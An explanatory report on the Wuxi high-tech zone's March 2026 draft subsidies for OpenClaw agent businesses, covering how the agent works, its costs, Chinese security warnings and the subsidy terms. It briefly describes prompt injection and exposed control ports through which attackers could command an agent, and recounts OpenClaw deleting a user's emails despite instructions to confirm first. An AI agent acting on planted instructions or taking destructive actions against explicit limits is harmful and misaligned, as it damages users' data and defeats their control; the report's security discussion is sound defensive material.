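# The Wuxi high-tech zone's proposed subsidies for OpenClaw agent businesses, March 2026

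## OpenClaw, one-person companies and the Wuxi high-tech zone before March 2026

On 9 March 2026 the high-tech zone of Wuxi, a manufacturing city in Jiangsu province, published twelve draft measures to attract people and businesses that build on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out tasks by itself, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The measures would offer support of up to 5 million yuan (about $725,000) for a single project. The offer drew attention because, as Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that day, Chinese regulators were already warning about the access to personal data that OpenClaw needs.

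### How OpenClaw carries out a task

Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, calls OpenClaw a harness for AI models. The user picks a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw supplies instructions for breaking a goal into smaller jobs, connections to other software, and a memory. It works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic and with Chinese ones such as Kimi and MiniMax. It runs on a computer the user controls, such as a laptop, a machine at home or a rented cloud server, and the user talks to it through an ordinary chat app.

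Suppose the owner of a small parts business messages OpenClaw from her phone, asking it to find the supplier's latest email, check whether the delivery date clashes with anything in her calendar, and draft a reply. The message goes first to the gateway, OpenClaw's central, always-on program. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the software, describes how a separate module for each chat app converts the message into a standard format before the gateway passes it to the right agent.

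Next OpenClaw puts together the text that the language model will read. According to *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, this includes standing instructions, material on the installed skills and some background files from the user's workspace. OpenClaw also adds the conversation so far. The model cannot open an inbox itself, so it returns a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, to search the mail for a certain sender. OpenClaw runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model then requests the calendar, and OpenClaw reads it, adds the result and sends the text back again. According to *ClawMobile* (2026), a paper on running such agents on phones, the loop ends when the model returns plain text with no tool call, which is the answer the owner sees on her phone. OpenClaw also saves a record of the session. Under the default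 settings of May 2026, the software cut off a run after 48 hours.

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so OpenClaw stores its memory in plain text files. The OpenClaw documentation describes a long-term file for lasting facts and decisions, loaded at the start of a session, and dated files for daily notes. If the owner writes "remember that this supplier ships late", the agent adds a line to one of these files, and the owner can open the file and delete the line.

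Skills are add-ons that extend what the agent can do. They are often made by third parties, and each usually consists of a folder with written instructions for a particular job and the tools needed for it. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agents by their design, reports that ClawHub, the public marketplace for skills, had more than 40,000 by April 2026. A small firm can write a skill for one trade without training a model, which probably helps explain why local governments thought an industry could grow around OpenClaw. But users also end up installing a lot of code written by strangers. OpenClaw's documentation, cited in TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?*, advises them to treat third-party skills as untrusted and to read them first.

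The agent can act without being sent a message. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, a template of instructions for the model, describes a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent about every 30 minutes by default so it can check for urgent mail or upcoming appointments.

### Access and running costs

Most of what people want from OpenClaw, such as answering mail, requires access to private accounts. According to *ASTELD*, the part of the program that carries out actions has the full privileges of the user account it runs under, typically the person's main login. The agent can therefore open, change or delete anything on the computer that the owner of the parts business can. OpenClaw's developers write in their *Security trust model* that the assistant can execute any command, read and write files, and message anyone if it has access to the channel.

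OpenClaw has controls that narrow this access, but a new user has to turn them on. The September 2026 version of OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* says that sandboxing, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, is off by default and that commands run without an approval prompt. The developers regard this as a deliberate convenience for a single trusted user. The *AGENTS.md* template tells the model to ask before it sends an email or posts in public, but this is only an instruction in the text the model reads, and the model may not follow it. An attacker can also get instructions into that text, a weakness known as prompt injection.

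The software is free, but AI companies charge for the model by the token, a unit of text a little shorter than a word. OpenClaw's *API usage and costs* lists model calls as the main expense. The supplier's email in the example took at least three calls, each of which sent the accumulated text again. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that this input drives the cost. The most expensive runs generally cost twice as much as the cheapest on the same problem, which makes it hard for a founder to budget for an agent. Spending more tokens did not bring a higher success rate.

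The choice of model matters even more. In *ShellBench* (2026), a November test of agents on everyday tasks, OpenClaw passed 63.0% of attempts with GPT-6.1 Sol, at an estimated 33 cents each, and 62.4% with GPT-6 Astra, at $1.94 each. At fifty such tasks a day, a user would pay about $16 or about $97 for nearly the same results. These estimates use list prices for models newer than any on sale in March, so they are a better guide to how much costs vary between models than to what a user in Wuxi would have paid at the time.

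Then there is the computer. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists "a machine that stays on" among the requirements, and at the default setting the heartbeat alone comes to some 48 wake-ups a day. A Chinese technology blogger, Yuan Guoxing, added up the bills in a post that Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) translated:

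| Item | Yuan's estimate |
|---|---|
| Mac mini computer to run it on | at least 4,300 yuan |
| or an entry-level cloud server | 50–200 yuan a month |
| Cheap Chinese model, light use | 30–80 yuan a month |
| Serious work | tens of yuan to 100 or more a day |
| Top models such as GPT | hundreds of yuan a day |

Yuan is only one blogger and was writing to complain, but the figures are in the right range. At the *ShellBench* rates, fifty tasks a day would cost roughly 115 yuan with the cheaper model and 670 yuan with the more expensive one.

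*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of what people posted about OpenClaw, found that users complained mainly about spending they couldn't see, rather than high prices. One user had set up alerts and scheduled clean-ups, but the agent still sent the model more than 100,000 tokens when the message was only the word "test".

### From a weekend project to a queue in Shenzhen

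Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, short for "WhatsApp Relay". In a post on the OpenClaw site, he recalled that it began as a weekend project. He renamed it Clawdis on 3 December and Clawdbot on 2 January 2026. Clawdbot was a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers asked him to reconsider the name. He changed it to Moltbot on 27 January, after the way lobsters molt, and to OpenClaw three days later. The logo remained a red lobster, and Chinese users began to call installing and training the agent "raising lobsters".

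By then people were using it to send email, summarise their inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Users of GitHub, the site where programmers share code, can give a star to projects they like. OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars at the end of January. On 3 March the blog mjtsai (2026) carried a note that it had passed 250,000 and overtaken React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages. Fudan University's *The Global Expansion of Open-Source AI Agents and the EU’s Industrial Dilemma* (2026) put the count at more than 325,000 later that month. Starring a project takes almost no effort, so these numbers are a better measure of curiosity than of use.

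In mid-February Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and "stay open and independent". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the company's continued support for the project in a statement quoted in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026). OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, so its creator's move to an American company did not shut Chinese firms out. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and JD.com all adopted OpenClaw or a spin-off within weeks.

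Accounts differ on why it spread so fast there. An executive at the IT company NTT Data told Gordon that young people in China take to new technology. China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026) gives more weight to the low price of calling Chinese models, which matters a lot when each task needs several calls, and to strong competition among cloud companies. Those companies also stood to gain from the craze, since every agent run in the cloud needs a rented server and uses tokens.

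Tencent's public OpenClaw installation session grew out of a staff giveaway, according to Zhong Yucheng of Tencent Cloud, who was interviewed in KrASIA's *Tencent gets bolder with agentic AI as OpenClaw sparks hype and competition*. On 1 March his team offered colleagues several hundred free trial vouchers, which were claimed in under 20 seconds. Many of those colleagues then asked how to install the software, so the team planned an outdoor session for staff and opened it to the public after others suggested doing so. On Friday 6 March nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, lined up with their laptops outside the company's Shenzhen headquarters. Their need for help suggests that the software was not yet ready for ordinary users. Engineers elsewhere were soon charging 500 yuan to install it at a customer's home or office, and more to remove it.

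Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, released its draft measures the next day. Wuxi's followed two days later, according to Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026).

### The one-person company

Both drafts pair OpenClaw with the one-person company, or OPC, a term used in two senses. Gordon defines it by ownership, as a firm whose founder is the sole shareholder. The Wuxi zone defines it by who does the work, as a firm whose founder completes "the entire business chain" alone with the help of AI, and this definition explains the policy. A factory with one owner and thirty employees would meet only Gordon's definition.

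Officials linked one-person companies to agents because an agent can do work that would otherwise need staff, such as answering customers, keeping the diary and chasing invoices. In March, China Daily summarised media reports that described the OpenClaw "lobster" craze as a sign that AI was moving from conversation to action, to the benefit of one-person businesses. Longgang's officials named one of their proposed vouchers after "OpenClaw digital employees".

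A founder who uses OpenClaw in place of staff still has to check its work. Even with the stronger models of November 2026, it failed more than a third of the everyday tasks in *ShellBench*. Yuan complained that you spend your time training the lobster and then work like a dog to pay for its food. These problems don't rule out a useful business, but they do suggest that a solo founder with an agent needs more time and cash than the enthusiasts allowed for, and a local government can help with the cash.

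Officials had also backed the idea before the queue at Tencent. The preamble to the Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (Several Measures to Support the Development of OpenClaw and OPCs) cites a Shenzhen action plan for 2026–2027 that aims to make the city a leader in one-person AI start-ups. The Wuxi high-tech zone had gone further and opened premises.

### The Wuxi zone and its plans before OpenClaw

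A national high-tech zone is an area that China's central government has designated for technology industries. There are more than 170, and Wuxi's dates from 1992. Its administration also governs the surrounding district, Xinwu, so it has its own budget and most of the powers of a local government. It can construct buildings and rent them out cheaply, give companies grants and prizes, pay for computing power, and offer allowances to people who move there. It cannot change national taxes or relax national rules on data and security. The zones compete for companies, often by publishing lists of subsidies.

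The Wuxi zone covers 220 square kilometres, according to Zhang in *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*. Its main industries are integrated circuits, the Internet of Things (sensors and machines that exchange data over a network) and intelligent equipment such as industrial robots. The draft reflects this focus on manufacturing. Cang (2026) reports in *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* that the largest sum was for breakthroughs in areas such as robots and smart inspection.

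The zone opened its one-person company (OPC) community on 8 December 2025, in Wuxi's first industrial park specialising in AI. China Daily's *WND launches OPC community* describes two pilot sites. The Magic Cube Space is meant for showing products and finding investors, and uses computing power from a partnership between the city and iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. The Nuancun Digital Nomad Village has shared workspaces and apartments in traditional-style houses. The zone promised founders computing power and data. It also said it would encourage local manufacturers to let founders test products in working factories, which may be more useful to a newcomer in industrial software than free workspace. The park's technology platform already offered 50 AI products for manufacturing.

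OpenClaw does not appear in that account. On the day of the launch, Steinberger's program was two weeks old, was called Clawdis and was hardly known outside a circle of programmers. The zone therefore already had its one-person companies, computing power and link to the factories three months before it wrote a policy around OpenClaw. The craze gave the zone a well-known product and a reason to move quickly.

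Wuxi and Longgang both presented their drafts as part of action plans for "AI Plus", Beijing's programme for bringing AI into every major part of the economy. Local governments commonly do this to show that their spending serves a national aim. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the programme's goals in August 2025, including adoption of smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The five-year plan released in early March 2026 repeated the commitment. The programme does not mention OpenClaw and did not oblige any district to subsidise it.

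The Wuxi zone published a draft for comment on 9 March, which is not binding and does not entitle any company to money. Usually, the department that wrote the draft collects responses from companies and the public, revises the text, and has it checked against national law, including rules that limit subsidies favouring particular firms. The zone's leadership then approves a final version with start and expiry dates. The zone pays subsidies only after officials publish application rules and decide which applicants qualify. Before approval, the zone can change the amounts or let the draft lapse.

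## February to mid-March 2026: early official warnings and the experts quoted by the Global Times

### Official warnings before the Wuxi draft

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the first official alert about OpenClaw on 5 February, just over a month before the Wuxi zone published its draft on 9 March. Its monitoring had found copies of OpenClaw running on default or badly chosen settings, which left them open to cyberattacks and leaks. StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks*, which draws on Reuters, notes that the alert was not a ban. The ministry told organisations to find out which of their installations were reachable from the internet, and to tighten identity checks and access controls. GMT Eight's *Local Policies Experiment With “Lobster” AI Agents* (2026) lists further advice from the ministry, including encryption, security audits and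 a review of permissions and passwords.

Settings matter because the agent receives messages through the gateway, a program that is always running. If the owner leaves the gateway's control port open to the internet without a password, a stranger who finds it can give the agent orders, which the agent will carry out with the owner's access. The owner loses very little by closing the port, since the agent can still do the same work.

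OpenClaw was already in the news that week because of Moltbook, a new social network advertised as only for OpenClaw bots. On Monday, the security firm Wiz had said that a major flaw in the network exposed private data on thousands of people. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which are among China's largest companies, were already renting out servers to run OpenClaw. The ministry's alert advised people on how to run the software, so a local official could read it and still think a subsidy acceptable if recipients set up OpenClaw properly.

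In early March, a stricter warning was aimed at government itself. Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with the National Administration of State Secrets Protection urged government agencies to exercise "extreme caution". The account pointed out that downloads from Chinese IP addresses were rising fast, and that since January the Chinese-language documents had drawn more views than those in any other language except English. These facts show how far interest in OpenClaw had spread, but they are not evidence of a leak. The concern still makes sense for an office with confidential papers, because an employee who installs the agent on a work computer may give it access to every document they can open, and the agent usually sends what it reads to the company that runs the model.

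The warning covered agencies' own use of OpenClaw, so it did not rule out paying companies to use the software. But Longgang's draft, released that weekend, came close to conflicting with the warning. According to GMT Eight, the draft listed e-government among the fields in which Longgang would reward OpenClaw projects.

On Sunday 8 March, Xinhua, the national news agency, introduced OpenClaw on its official WeChat account with a risk warning. "Raising crayfish" was among the most discussed topics on the social network Weibo that day. Another trending topic was that DeepSeek, the name of both a Chinese AI company and its chatbot, had suggested that average users wait and see before installing OpenClaw.

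### The Global Times report of 8 March

The Global Times is a state-run newspaper published under People's Daily, the Communist Party's official paper. Its editorials favour Chinese technology on security grounds. For example, after a government database warned in July 2026 of a backdoor in the American programming tool Claude Code, the paper argued in an editorial that real security requires independent control of the whole hardware and software supply chain. People's Daily Online republished the editorial as *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026). This editorial position is relevant when the paper's interviewees recommend Chinese products.

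Its English report on OpenClaw came out at 9.03 on the Sunday evening. It describes the software as built to get things done rather than to chat, and says it therefore needs extensive permissions over the user's files and applications. It also covers the queue at Tencent and an invitation-only trial of Xiaomi's own agent, miclaw. Xiaomi advised enthusiasts to back up their data first and to try the product in a controlled environment.

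The main commentator is Liu Dingding, whom the paper calls a veteran industry analyst. It mentions no employer or background in security. Liu said the internet giants were enthusiastic about OpenClaw because it would create a great market opportunity for their cloud services and ecosystems. He acknowledged potential risks, but said homegrown alternatives could address some of them in future. He does not say in the article which risks he meant or how a Chinese product would address them.

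His commercial point fits what the companies did next. Two days later, *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products* (Cheng, 2026) described Chinese tech giants as scrambling to release their own versions. Tencent then launched QClaw, which lets people control OpenClaw from WeChat, according to Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026). Liu's remark about risk is harder to assess because it is so short.

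The paper describes the other interviewee, Kevin Lin, as a tech enthusiast who had recently managed to install OpenClaw. He had connected it to several messaging apps and management tools so he could have the AI do things for him even without his laptop. He also said, correctly, that OpenClaw's ability depends greatly on the underlying language model. Lin was describing his own experience of a new tool, and he did not mention security.

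The report also quotes ratsxp, an X user with more than 17,000 followers, who wrote that China is more enthusiastic about technology than anywhere else. The comment does not address whether the software is safe.

The Global Times report appeared the evening before the Wuxi zone published its draft, so none of these people was judging Wuxi's measures. The only locality the report names is Longgang, and it describes the awards proposed there without quoting Liu or Lin on them.

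### Experts in the paper's coverage after 9 March

The Global Times appears not to have published an English report that week in which experts discuss Wuxi. Its English story of 11 March on the national computer emergency team's warning, *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw* (2026), quotes no outside experts and doesn't mention the city. The paper's Chinese-language coverage mentioned the Wuxi draft in an opinion piece and a longer news report.

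The opinion piece, dated 11 March, is by Liu Wei, a professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications who directs its laboratory for human-computer interaction and cognitive engineering. In *构建本土化生态,为“安全养龙虾”护航* (Build a homegrown ecosystem to protect "safe lobster-raising"), Liu Wei (2026) praised the Wuxi and Longgang drafts for giving the craze a rational direction. He highlighted a clause in Wuxi's draft that would bar access to sensitive data directories and make cloud platforms apply least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs. He was the only one of the newspaper's experts to comment on the Wuxi draft itself, and he didn't discuss whether the subsidies were good value.

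Most of his article develops a point that Liu Dingding had made in a single remark. He argued that people who install open-source software themselves may leave ports open or run code with a backdoor in it, and will probably have to bear any losses alone. A company's product goes through testing before release and comes with encryption, access controls and logs, and the company can patch flaws quickly. Regulators can supervise a few large Chinese suppliers more easily than many private installations, and data can stay inside the country. He concluded that most users and small firms should leave building agents to leading companies with security credentials.

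This is a reasoned argument, but much of it has little to do with where a product comes from. Any competent supplier, including a foreign one, could provide testing, logs and quick patches. Liu Wei also tends to treat OpenClaw as a model. He worries that models not adapted to China may produce unlawful content, but a user with that worry could keep OpenClaw and switch to a Chinese model such as Kimi.

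The news report, *“养龙虾”爆火背后* (Behind the "lobster-raising" boom), appeared on the paper's Chinese website, Huanqiu, on 13 March. It quotes Wang Liejun, a security expert at the Chinese cybersecurity company Qi An Xin. He said a skill can read and write files, run any code and use the network, which gives it more access than most company employees have. An attacker who takes over the agent gains all of those permissions, along with the passwords and the keys to any cryptocurrency wallet. Wang also warned that many users had put OpenClaw's management interface on the open internet without changing the default login.

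Wang recommended running the agent on a virtual machine (a simulated computer kept apart from the real one) or a spare computer, rather than the machine used for daily work. He also advised users to get skills only from trusted sources and to limit the agent to particular folders with nothing sensitive in them. Qi An Xin sells protection against these dangers, so it benefits when companies worry about them, but anyone can follow most of this advice without buying anything. Wang doesn't discuss Wuxi. The article mentions the zone's draft later, in a passage on local subsidies.

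The other industry insiders interviewed for that report are unnamed. An engineer at Tencent Cloud described OpenClaw as a cheap digital employee that never rests and lets a solo founder do a team's repetitive work. A Baidu engineer was more restrained, saying that most people and companies were still installing it and trying it out. Both engineers work for companies that profit from OpenClaw's use, so the Baidu engineer's caution is more telling. The head of a technology department warned that an agent with free access might delete its owner's files by mistake, and that an agent's errors are harder to notice than a chatbot's.

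Qi An Xin tried to measure the problem in a report released on 16 March. *最新报告显示:“龙虾”部署最集中的国家是美国和中国* (Latest report shows "lobster" deployments concentrated in the US and China) (Guo and Chi, 2026) gives the main figures. As of 13 March, the company had found 232,958 installations exposed to the internet worldwide, of which 20,471, or nearly 9%, might contain security flaws. Over 65% of OpenClaw installations were in the United States and China. The company named Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Hong Kong and Zhejiang as leading locations in China, but not Jiangsu, Wuxi's province. An exposed installation isn't necessarily compromised, so these figures don't measure how much harm had occurred.

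Gong Yushan, who heads Qi An Xin's AI company, told the paper that businesses wanted to use OpenClaw but didn't dare to, partly because they couldn't see how many copies were running on their own systems. The group's chairman, Qi Xiangdong, described a carmaker whose employees in several cities had lost control of their computers. He said only that OpenClaw was suspected, so the case is weak evidence.

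A Global Times commentary from the same period, reposted by the Shanghai Information Office as *‘OpenClaw craze’ inspires the future* (2026), welcomed both the craze and the official alerts. It predicted that Chinese agents would surpass OpenClaw and said ordinary people should take responsibility for their own information security. Liu Wei had doubted that most users could do this, so he wanted companies to do it for them.

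### Whether a homegrown agent would be safer

A Chinese product could reduce some of the risks these experts describe. Huanqiu cites an industry ministry reminder that such software may illegally send sensitive information to servers abroad. This is less likely with an agent that uses a Chinese model and stores its data in China, and Chinese regulators can more easily hold its supplier to account. A supplier can also ship safer default settings, which would address much of what the ministry found in February.

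Wide permissions are a different problem because the agent's job requires them. An agent that answers its owner's mail must be able to read and send mail, no matter who developed it. A Chinese agent with that access could follow a hidden instruction in a message and forward the owner's correspondence, just as OpenClaw could.

The agent can also do damage with no attacker involved. Fudan University recounts that a safety specialist at Meta used OpenClaw on her real inbox after weeks of practice on a simulated one. She had told it repeatedly not to act without confirmation, but it began rapidly deleting her emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. OpenClaw probably lost her instruction when it compressed the earlier conversation because the inbox was so large. Any agent that shortens its history like this could make the same mistake.

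Using a Chinese model such as Kimi instead of GPT does not remove the chance of error either. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) quotes Tiezhen Wang of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He explained that language models predict the probability of the next word, so there is always a small chance of a wrong answer, and that OpenClaw turns the wrong words into actions.

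Homegrown products can also introduce new flaws. Qihoo 360, one of China's best-known security companies, built an assistant called 360 Security Claw on top of OpenClaw and released it in March. According to the OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026), the company accidentally left a private encryption key in the installation package. An attacker with such a key can pose as the company's servers and intercept or alter what users send. Liu Wei's argument depends on established companies testing their products thoroughly before release, which Qihoo 360 failed to do.

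The device makers probably offer the best case for Liu Dingding's view. Caixin Global reports that Xiaomi, Honor and Huawei all launched agent products in March, and a company that controls a phone's operating software could in principle let an agent open only one folder or app. A Chinese agent that can open only a firm's supplier emails is safer than OpenClaw running under the owner's full login, but the protection comes from the narrower access, and OpenClaw would also be safer if it were limited to the same emails.

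## 9 March 2026: the subsidies the Wuxi zone proposed

The draft's full title is *关于支持OpenClaw等开源社区项目与OPC社区融合发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*, or Several Measures to Support the Integrated Development of OpenClaw and Other Open-Source Community Projects with OPC Communities (Draft for Comment). Because the title includes "other" projects, officials could apply the same measures to whatever open-source agent replaced OpenClaw.

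The zone released the draft on a Monday, and ChainCatcher's *Wuxi High-tech Zone in Jiangsu Province released 12 guidelines for "breeding crayfish"* (2026) reported it by 2.21 that afternoon, with the 5 million yuan in its headline. Nobody could claim the money yet. Zhang wrote the same day that the measures were open for public feedback, and Caixin also called them drafts. CnTechPost's *Chinese local governments roll out subsidies to attract OpenClaw AI developers* called Longgang's document a draft but wrote that Wuxi had "issued 12 policies", which could easily have led readers to think the zone was already taking applications.

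The terms below mostly follow a digest of several local drafts by Xinhua, *多地宣布下场“养龙虾”* (Several places announce they are joining in "raising lobsters"), which draws on the newspaper Wuxi Daily and the zone's own news account. It lists these offers of money or space:

| Measure | Who would qualify | What the zone would pay | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free deployment | Local cloud platforms that install OpenClaw and provide development toolkits for free | The full cost | 1 million yuan |
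| Computing | Users of the zone's AI computing platform, for research and development | A subsidy based on actual spending | 300,000 yuan a year |
| Data labelling | Buyers of labelling services | A subsidy towards the fees | 500,000 yuan |
| Data purchases | Buyers of data | A subsidy towards the price | 100,000 yuan |
| Industrial models | Developers whose model completes a national-level filing | A reward | 500,000 yuan |
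| Technical breakthroughs | Projects in areas such as robots and smart inspection | "Support" | 5 million yuan |
| Joint labs and standards | Leading manufacturers | A reward | 1 million yuan |
| Demonstration projects | Companies that win a place in a yearly selection | 20% of what they spent on the technology | 2 million yuan |
| Offices for start-ups | New projects | Free rent | 3 years |
| Offices for high-growth companies | Companies the zone considers high-growth | A rent subsidy | 5 years, 3,000 square metres a year |
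| Living costs | Outstanding OpenClaw contributors starting a business in the zone for the first time | A living subsidy | 120,000 yuan |

The remaining measures deal with security, certification and help for companies selling abroad, and carry no stated sums.

### Installation, computing and data

The subsidy for free deployment would go to the cloud platform. Users would get free help installing OpenClaw at what the draft calls an "OpenClaw service zone", and the platform would recover its costs from the Wuxi zone. Engineers elsewhere were charging 500 yuan for a home installation, so 1 million yuan would pay for 2,000 at that price. A platform serving many people in one place could probably do each installation for less.

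The subsidy is a cheap way to help people who want the software but can't set it up. But cloud companies gain from every new user, and Tencent had already held its installation session without a subsidy. The zone would therefore risk paying platforms for work they would have done anyway, unless it limited the money to helping users the companies would otherwise ignore. The platforms would also have to meet security conditions, including least privilege.

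Under the proposed computing subsidy, people who train or test models on the zone's AI computing platform would receive up to 300,000 yuan a year, based on what they actually spent. Reports disagree about whether that limit applies to each company or each project. Coinlive, relaying the crypto news service PANews, gives the limit as per project, while Xinhua has *每家单位* ("each entity").

The Xinhua version is more likely to be right, because its sources were the local paper and the zone. A limit per project would also be easy to get around, since a founder could split one product into three projects and triple the subsidy. For a founder with a single product, the limit is the same under either reading.

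The sources also disagree over who can apply for the computing subsidy. Coinlive, CnTechPost and Zhang say it is for one-person company projects, while Xinhua's wording covers anyone who uses the platform for research and development, which would include a chip company with 500 engineers. The narrower reading is plausible because the draft's title pairs open-source projects with one-person companies, but the zone would have needed to clarify this in any final version.

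Neither reading obviously covers the tokens a founder's agent uses, because the AI company that sells them probably runs its model on servers outside the zone's computing platform. A founder who ran an open model on the zone's own machines might qualify, but only while she was developing a product. Once the agent was answering customers' emails every day, the spending would be hard to count as research.

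Labelling means marking up examples for a model to learn from, such as circling the scratch in each of several thousand photographs of a gear. The zone would pay up to 500,000 yuan towards labelling and up to 100,000 yuan towards buying data. The draft gives no reason for the difference, but the larger labelling subsidy suits manufacturing. A company that wants to detect faults on a particular production line usually can't buy suitable photographs, because how a fault looks depends on the part, the machine and the lighting. It has to collect its own and pay someone to label them.

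### Industrial models and "national approval"

The draft would pay 500,000 yuan for a "vertical" model, meaning one built for a single industry or job. It gives two examples, quality inspection and predictive maintenance. A predictive maintenance model uses readings such as a motor's vibration and temperature to estimate when the motor is likely to fail, so that the factory can replace a bearing during planned downtime instead of interrupting production.

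Cang describes these as models developed "using OpenClaw", which is slightly misleading because OpenClaw isn't a tool for training models. It could, however, act on a model's output. Once the maintenance model flags a bearing, for example, an OpenClaw agent could check whether there is a spare in stock, draft the order and message the supervisor. Xinhua's version refers to the use of "various open-source tools", so a developer could apparently win the reward without using OpenClaw.

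Cang also writes that projects must "obtain national approval", but the Chinese term, *国家级备案*, means a national-level filing. The most likely candidate is the register of generative AI services kept by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A list of new rules from March by Han Kun Law Offices (2026) includes the regulator's notice of 17 March publishing the services filed in January and February. It also includes a notice of 12 March with the sixteenth batch of filed "deep synthesis" algorithms, which generate or alter text, images or sound.

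When a company files a service, officials assess it before adding it to the register, and the company can fail. The officials check things like unlawful content and the handling of training data. They don't judge whether the model is good at finding cracks in a casting, so a filing is weak evidence that a factory should buy it.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public. A model that inspects gearboxes inside one factory would normally be exempt, so its developer would have no reason to file and, without a filing, would not receive the reward. The zone may have had in mind models sold widely as online services, or it may have meant some other register, though Xinhua doesn't name one. As worded, the condition suits a large general-purpose industrial model much better than the small, specialised tool that a solo founder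 might build.

### The 5 million yuan for breakthroughs

The biggest award is for projects that use OpenClaw or other open-source tools to develop key technologies. The proposal's examples are "embodied intelligent" robots and smart inspection. An embodied robot uses AI to perceive its surroundings and act on them. It could adjust its grip to pick up a part lying at the wrong angle, which an ordinary factory arm would miss because it repeats a fixed movement.

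Fang, a professor at the business school CEIBS, wrote in *China's OpenClaw craze* (2026) that Longgang and Wuxi were offering up to 4 million and 5 million yuan "in compute subsidies". The Wuxi figure is wrong. Wuxi's computing subsidy is capped at 300,000 yuan a year, and CnTechPost, Cang and Xinhua all tie the 5 million to technical breakthroughs. The mistake may have started with Longgang, whose draft puts a 4 million yuan offer for demonstration projects under a heading that also mentions computing power. A founder who rents 2 million yuan of computing in Wuxi in a year would have to pay at least 1.7 million of it herself.

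It is less clear what the 5 million yuan would pay for. For industrial models and joint labs, Xinhua uses the word for a reward, which a government normally pays after the work is done. For breakthroughs it uses the vaguer word "support", which could mean a research grant paid in stages, a refund of costs or a prize at the end. The difference matters a great deal to a small company, because one with 200,000 yuan in the bank can't spend two years developing a robot in the hope of a prize.

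An earlier city-level draft on software, *无锡市促进软件产业高质量发展的若干政策措施* (Several Policy Measures to Promote the High-Quality Development of Wuxi's Software Industry), also offered up to 5 million yuan for research on core technologies, with more for exceptional projects. For open-source projects, it offered 10% of what the company had invested, up to 1 million yuan. The zone probably took its ceilings from existing local practice and applied them to OpenClaw. If so, the 5 million yuan cap is weak evidence of what officials thought an OpenClaw project was worth.

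The accounts differ less sharply on the reward for joint laboratories. According to Xinhua, the zone proposed up to 1 million yuan for leading manufacturers to head "AI + manufacturing" open-source labs and set open-source standards. According to CnTechPost, the money is for any company that takes the lead in developing an open-source framework or an industry standard. A small software company could conceivably qualify under CnTechPost's description, but not under Xinhua's. The two accounts may be describing different parts of the same measure.

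### Offices and living costs

New projects could get a rent-free office for up to three years. Cang specifies that this is for one-person company start-ups. It is probably the easiest offer in the draft for a solo founder to use, since it doesn't require inventing anything or winning a competition first.

High-growth companies could get a rent subsidy for up to five years, on up to 3,000 square metres a year. That is enough space for 250 people at 12 square metres each, so the zone clearly hoped that some of its one-person companies would grow or that bigger firms would move in. This measure could be worth more than the one in the headlines. Assuming a rent of 30 yuan a square metre per month, a company using the full allowance would save 1.08 million yuan a year, or 5.4 million over five years, if the zone paid all of the rent. The zone might pay only part of it.

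The English reports are least reliable on the living subsidy of up to 120,000 yuan. Cang writes that it is for "first-time entrepreneurs in the zone's OpenClaw community", while Zhang writes that it is for first-time entrepreneurs who make outstanding contributions in the district. According to Xinhua's Chinese text, it is for outstanding contributors to the OpenClaw open-source community who come to the zone to start a business for the first time.

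The two wordings describe different people. Under the Chinese wording, a programmer who has already started two companies in Shanghai could still qualify, because she would be new to the zone. A first-time founder who uses OpenClaw every day but has never contributed to the project probably could not. Someone who had set up in the zone's one-person company community when it opened in December apparently could not either. The zone was using this money to recruit skilled programmers from elsewhere.

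### A solo founder's first year

Suppose a programmer moves to the Wuxi zone to develop an agent that helps small factories track defective parts. She takes an office that would normally cost 1,500 yuan a month. In her first year she spends 60,000 yuan on the zone's computing platform, 40,000 on labelling photographs and 10,000 on data. Assume the zone adopts the draft unchanged and accepts all her applications.

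Xinhua gives the caps for computing, labelling and data but not the share of each bill that the zone would refund, so the table shows what she would get assuming a full refund and assuming a refund of half.

| Item | Her cost without help | Help if the zone refunds all | Help if the zone refunds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 18,000 yuan | 18,000 yuan | 18,000 yuan |
| Computing | 60,000 yuan | 60,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |
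| Labelling | 40,000 yuan | 40,000 yuan | 20,000 yuan |
| Data | 10,000 yuan | 10,000 yuan | 5,000 yuan |
| Total | 128,000 yuan | 128,000 yuan | 73,000 yuan |

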